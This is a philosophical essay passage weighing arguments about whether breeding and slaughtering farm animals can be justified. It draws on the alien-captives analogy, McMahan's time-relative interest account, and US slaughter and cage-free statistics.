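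The typical farmed land animal is a chicken. American plants slaughtered 9.58 billion young chickens in 2025, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *Poultry Slaughter 2025 Summary* (2026). They also slaughtered 128 million pigs and 29.8 million cattle, according to RFD-TV's *USDA Reports Reduced Red Meat Output in 2025*. That is about sixty chickens for every pig or cow. Nearly 6 percent of broilers died before slaughter in 2024. If the rate was similar in 2025, about 600 million died before slaughter that year.

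Browning and Veit describe broilers living in crowded indoor barns with poor air, unnatural lighting and nothing to occupy them. Farmers often keep sows in crates with hard slatted floors, where the animals cannot turn around or lie down comfortably. Conditions for laying hens are improving. The Humane League, which campaigns against cages, reports in *The Tipping Point* (2025) that the share of American hens living outside cages rose from 38.5 to 45.7 percent in the year to June 2025. That still left 154.9 million hens in cages. By May 2026 about 48 percent were cage-free, according to the Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics*.

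At the slaughterhouse, workers usually stun cattle with a bolt fired into the skull, and often use electricity for pigs. They hang chickens upside down by the legs on a moving line that drags their heads through electrified water, which paralyses them but may not make them unconscious. Workers then cut the animals' throats, and some animals are still conscious when this happens because stunning sometimes fails. Browning and Veit think that suffering at the end of a life is especially bad, because nothing good can come afterwards to make up for it. Their argument is more convincing for a person, who may care how her life ends, than for a chicken, but the pain is bad for the chicken whenever it comes.

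Godfrey-Smith tests whether a farmed animal's life is worth living by asking whether you would rather come back after death as that kind of animal or not come back at all. He would rather not come back than be an intensively farmed pig or chicken, and he has yet to meet anyone who definitely disagrees. But he would choose life on one of the better humane farms over nothing. He calls modern factory farming a betrayal of the old relationship in which people gave animals real protection and a peaceful life. His test has the same limit as Hoel's vote, because it offers only two options. Someone willing to return as a pig on a good farm would presumably prefer to return as a pig that nobody slaughtered, and the test leaves that option out.

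Browning and Veit respond to the argument that slaughter is a mercy for animals whose lives on the worst farms are so bad. They argue that the misery comes from the animals' surroundings, since rescued farm animals can live well in sanctuaries. This is a good answer for a sow in a crate, but it is less convincing for a broiler, because its growth would keep causing it pain in a sanctuary.

The terms of present farming therefore support the critics' case, as Alfino accepted, and would do so even if the village bargain were fair. But bad terms on most farms are not an objection to a farmer who gives a small flock a long and comfortable life. Such farming costs more, and McMahan expects it would make meat a luxury that only the rich could eat regularly, though he thinks eating less meat would probably improve most people's health.

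### Dread and human culture

Hoel's captives know what will happen to them, and a captive of 59 might think of little else. Farmed animals probably do not have this knowledge. In Philosophy Now, Rhys Southan argues that they do not feel the horror and existential anguish that humans would feel in their place, and calls the alien story "something of a cheat" for ignoring this difference.

The difference in dread helps defenders of farming, but only to a limited extent. Suppose the aliens hide the slaughter by telling the captives that everyone moves to a pleasant island at 60 and forging cheerful letters from those who have gone. The captives now live without dread, and their lives are better for it, but few people would conclude that the aliens may kill them. The lie also takes away their chance to protest. Dread therefore makes the killing worse, but it is not the main reason the killing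 is wrong.

A lack of understanding can also add to suffering. A human prisoner can learn that a journey in a crowded lorry will last two hours, while a pig cannot know that it will end. The judges in the Saikewicz case gave weight to a similar fact about chemotherapy. It is uncertain how much animals understand about death. Browning and Veit leave the question open, but say that slaughter would harm an animal more if it knew its death was coming.

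The imagined captives also have human culture, as one of Hoel's readers objected. This weakens Hoel's case for reform over abolition, because we may want the captives' society to survive for its music and friendships, which a herd of cattle would not continue in the same way. It also weakens the critics' alien story, since part of our horror may be at the loss of those things. But culture cannot explain all of that horror, because hardly anyone would think it permissible for the aliens to eat human children they had raised without language or music.

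A defender can add that cattle need much less than people for a good life. A field, a herd and enough grass might satisfy a cow, while a human with only food and company would be missing a great deal. That makes it easier to offer cattle good terms, but it does not show that good terms can include slaughter.

### Weaker ties to the future

Death may also be less bad for an animal than for a person. Most animals have shorter lives ahead of them, with fewer kinds of good in them. McMahan's time-relative interest account adds another reason. It holds that how bad a death is for someone depends on how much good life she loses and how closely she is psychologically connected to the later self who would have enjoyed it. Memories, intentions and desires about the future strengthen that connection.

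McMahan supports this with an example. If the badness of death depended only on how much good life someone lost, and if we begin to exist at conception, then the worst time to die would be immediately after conception. But most people think it is much worse for a woman to die at twenty. McMahan thinks this is because an embryo has no mind to connect it to the adult it might become, whereas the woman has plans for her future and would later remember her present.

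Suppose a woman and a pig each lose ten good years by dying, and each year is worth 1. If the strength of the woman's connection to those years is 0.9 and the pig's is 0.2, her interest in living is worth 9 and the pig's is worth 2. These numbers are invented, and McMahan does not say exactly how to weigh the two factors. He suspects that pigs have stronger connections to their futures than cows do, and cows stronger connections than chickens. He thinks that painlessly killing an animal with no such connection would be much like preventing a similar animal from coming into existence.

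If McMahan is right, an elder killed by the superior species loses more than a pig killed by a farmer, even if the pig had equally good years ahead of it. A bargain that ends in death might then be acceptable for the pig even if it is not for the elder. But the same reasoning makes death a smaller loss for an infant or a man with a profound cognitive disability, so anyone who relies on it needs another reason to protect them.

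McMahan describes a case that is awkward for his account. An animal has a disease that will soon kill it painlessly. If we save it, it will have a few pleasant days, then five years that are neither good nor bad, and finally several weeks of intense suffering that nobody can prevent. Saving it seems wrong. But the animal has strong ties to itself over the next few days and very weak ties to itself in five years, so the account can imply that we should save it.

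To avoid this, McMahan adds the asymmetry that Pummer's example of Eve illustrated, on which the prospect of a bad life is a reason not to create someone, but the prospect of a good life is no reason to create her. If we apply this to lives that have already begun, the animal's later suffering counts in full, however weakly the animal is now connected to its future, and we should not save it. But the revised account may still imply that we should let an animal die when saving it would cause it a few days of moderate suffering now, followed by five neutral years and then ten happy ones. McMahan concedes that this seems implausible.

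In *Is Death Bad for a Cow?*, Bradley defends a simpler view, which applies the comparative definition of harm to a whole life. On this view, death can be bad for a cow even if she never thinks about her future. If she would have enjoyed grazing next year, she loses something by dying now, as does a toddler who has no idea what death is. Bradley also doubts that cows live only in the present, since a cow that walks to a distant patch of grass seems to want something she does not have yet. His view gives a more natural answer than McMahan's about the sick animals but a less natural one about embryos, so neither has a clear advantage.

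The discount is also very hard to estimate. *Animals, mental time travel and the harm of death* (2026), a conference abstract, argues that nobody can say confidently whether any nonhuman animal can recall its past and imagine its future. Even without that ability, animals might have lasting projects and ties to their later selves. Anyone who puts a pig's connection to its future at 0.2 rather than 0.6 is therefore guessing, and using 0.6 instead would triple the weight of the pig's interest in living.

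### How much the stronger party needs

The stories usually omit how badly the stronger party needs its meal. Southan points out that some aliens might be unable to live healthily on plants, and that vegans usually make an exception for people in that position. Need can affect whether killing is justified. McMahan thinks most people would let surgeons painlessly kill one chimpanzee if its organs would save two five-year-old children, though virtually nobody would let them kill another child.

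Most shoppers in rich countries do not have such a reason. McMahan argues that we should weigh the life an animal loses against the extra pleasure of eating meat instead of a good meal without it. He imagines an animal that provides twenty people with one meal each, and a few minutes of slightly greater pleasure. He finds it hard to believe that this could outweigh several years of the animal's life, even if we heavily discount those years because the animal has weak ties to its future.

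A cow provides far more than twenty meals. RFD-TV's figures imply that each animal produced about 875 pounds of beef in 2025, enough for up to 1,750 half-pound meals. If each meal gives someone five minutes of extra pleasure, the total is about 146 hours, or six days, while the cow loses nearly thirty years of life. A broiler provides about five pounds of meat, or ten meals, which give only fifty minutes of extra pleasure. The comparison would change if people enjoyed meat far more intensely than animals enjoy anything, but McMahan observes that many animals also take great pleasure in eating.

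This difference in need helps the critics, because ordinary meat eating is harder to justify than killing by aliens who would otherwise starve. However, it only affects the terms of the bargain, since a stronger need could justify more harm. The argument also assumes that the animal's interests may be weighed against the eater's. If an animal has the kind of right that Regan describes, it might be wrong for even starving aliens to kill it for food.

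### Aliens who are vegan

Southan, a former vegan, raises another objection to the alien story by imagining that the invaders follow vegan rules. They would not farm us, but they could take our whole harvest, because veganism does not limit how many plants anyone may gather. They could knock down our cities to build their own, fence us out, and poison us as pests when we came back for food. People who grow crops do much the same to wild animals. Southan concludes that humans cannot consistently treat other animals as they would want more powerful beings to treat them. He thinks any sacrifice short of human extinction is a token compromise.

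Southan is right that giving up meat would not end the harm people do to animals, and that vegan aliens could be terrible neighbours. That is a reason to take more care when clearing land and to be more careful about poisoning wildlife, but it does not justify breeding animals for slaughter. A driver cannot remove every risk to pedestrians, but that does not permit her to run one over. Southan also says that ending factory farming would be excellent news for the animals on those farms.

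Godfrey-Smith's distinction between hunting or fishing and farming strengthens this reply. People who hunt or fish for wild animals affect only how and when those animals die. A farmer brings about an animal's birth, controls most of the good and bad things that happen to it, and usually arranges its death. People may be unable to avoid competing with wild animals for land and food, but they have no conflict with future farmed pigs unless somebody breeds them.

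### Other ways to keep the animals

Hoel's politician can only reform the farms or let the captives die out. People deciding the future of farm animals have more options, such as keeping small protected herds so that a breed survives. Godfrey-Smith thinks that free-range egg farming could continue without slaughter, and perhaps dairy farming too. He knows of a dairy in Australia that keeps cows and calves together for a long time, and he suggests that cows could retire when they stop giving milk. Egg farmers would also have to support male chickens, which lay no eggs. If meat grown from animal cells becomes cheap and popular, most farming for slaughter might disappear anyway. Godfrey-Smith himself would prefer to return a good deal of land to the wild and keep some humane farms, including some that kill their animals.

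These options change what a guardian should accept. A guardian who would agree to have a ewe slaughtered at six years old to save her from starving should refuse if a sanctuary has room for her. Sanctuaries could not take in every animal now on farms, but they would not need to if farmers gradually bred fewer animals.

A few herds would be enough to save pigs from extinction. A defender may object that they are a poor substitute for the 128 million pigs that American farms send to slaughter in a year. But if he wants that many pigs to live, he has to show that their lives are good, and he cannot do that while so many farmers keep sows in crates.
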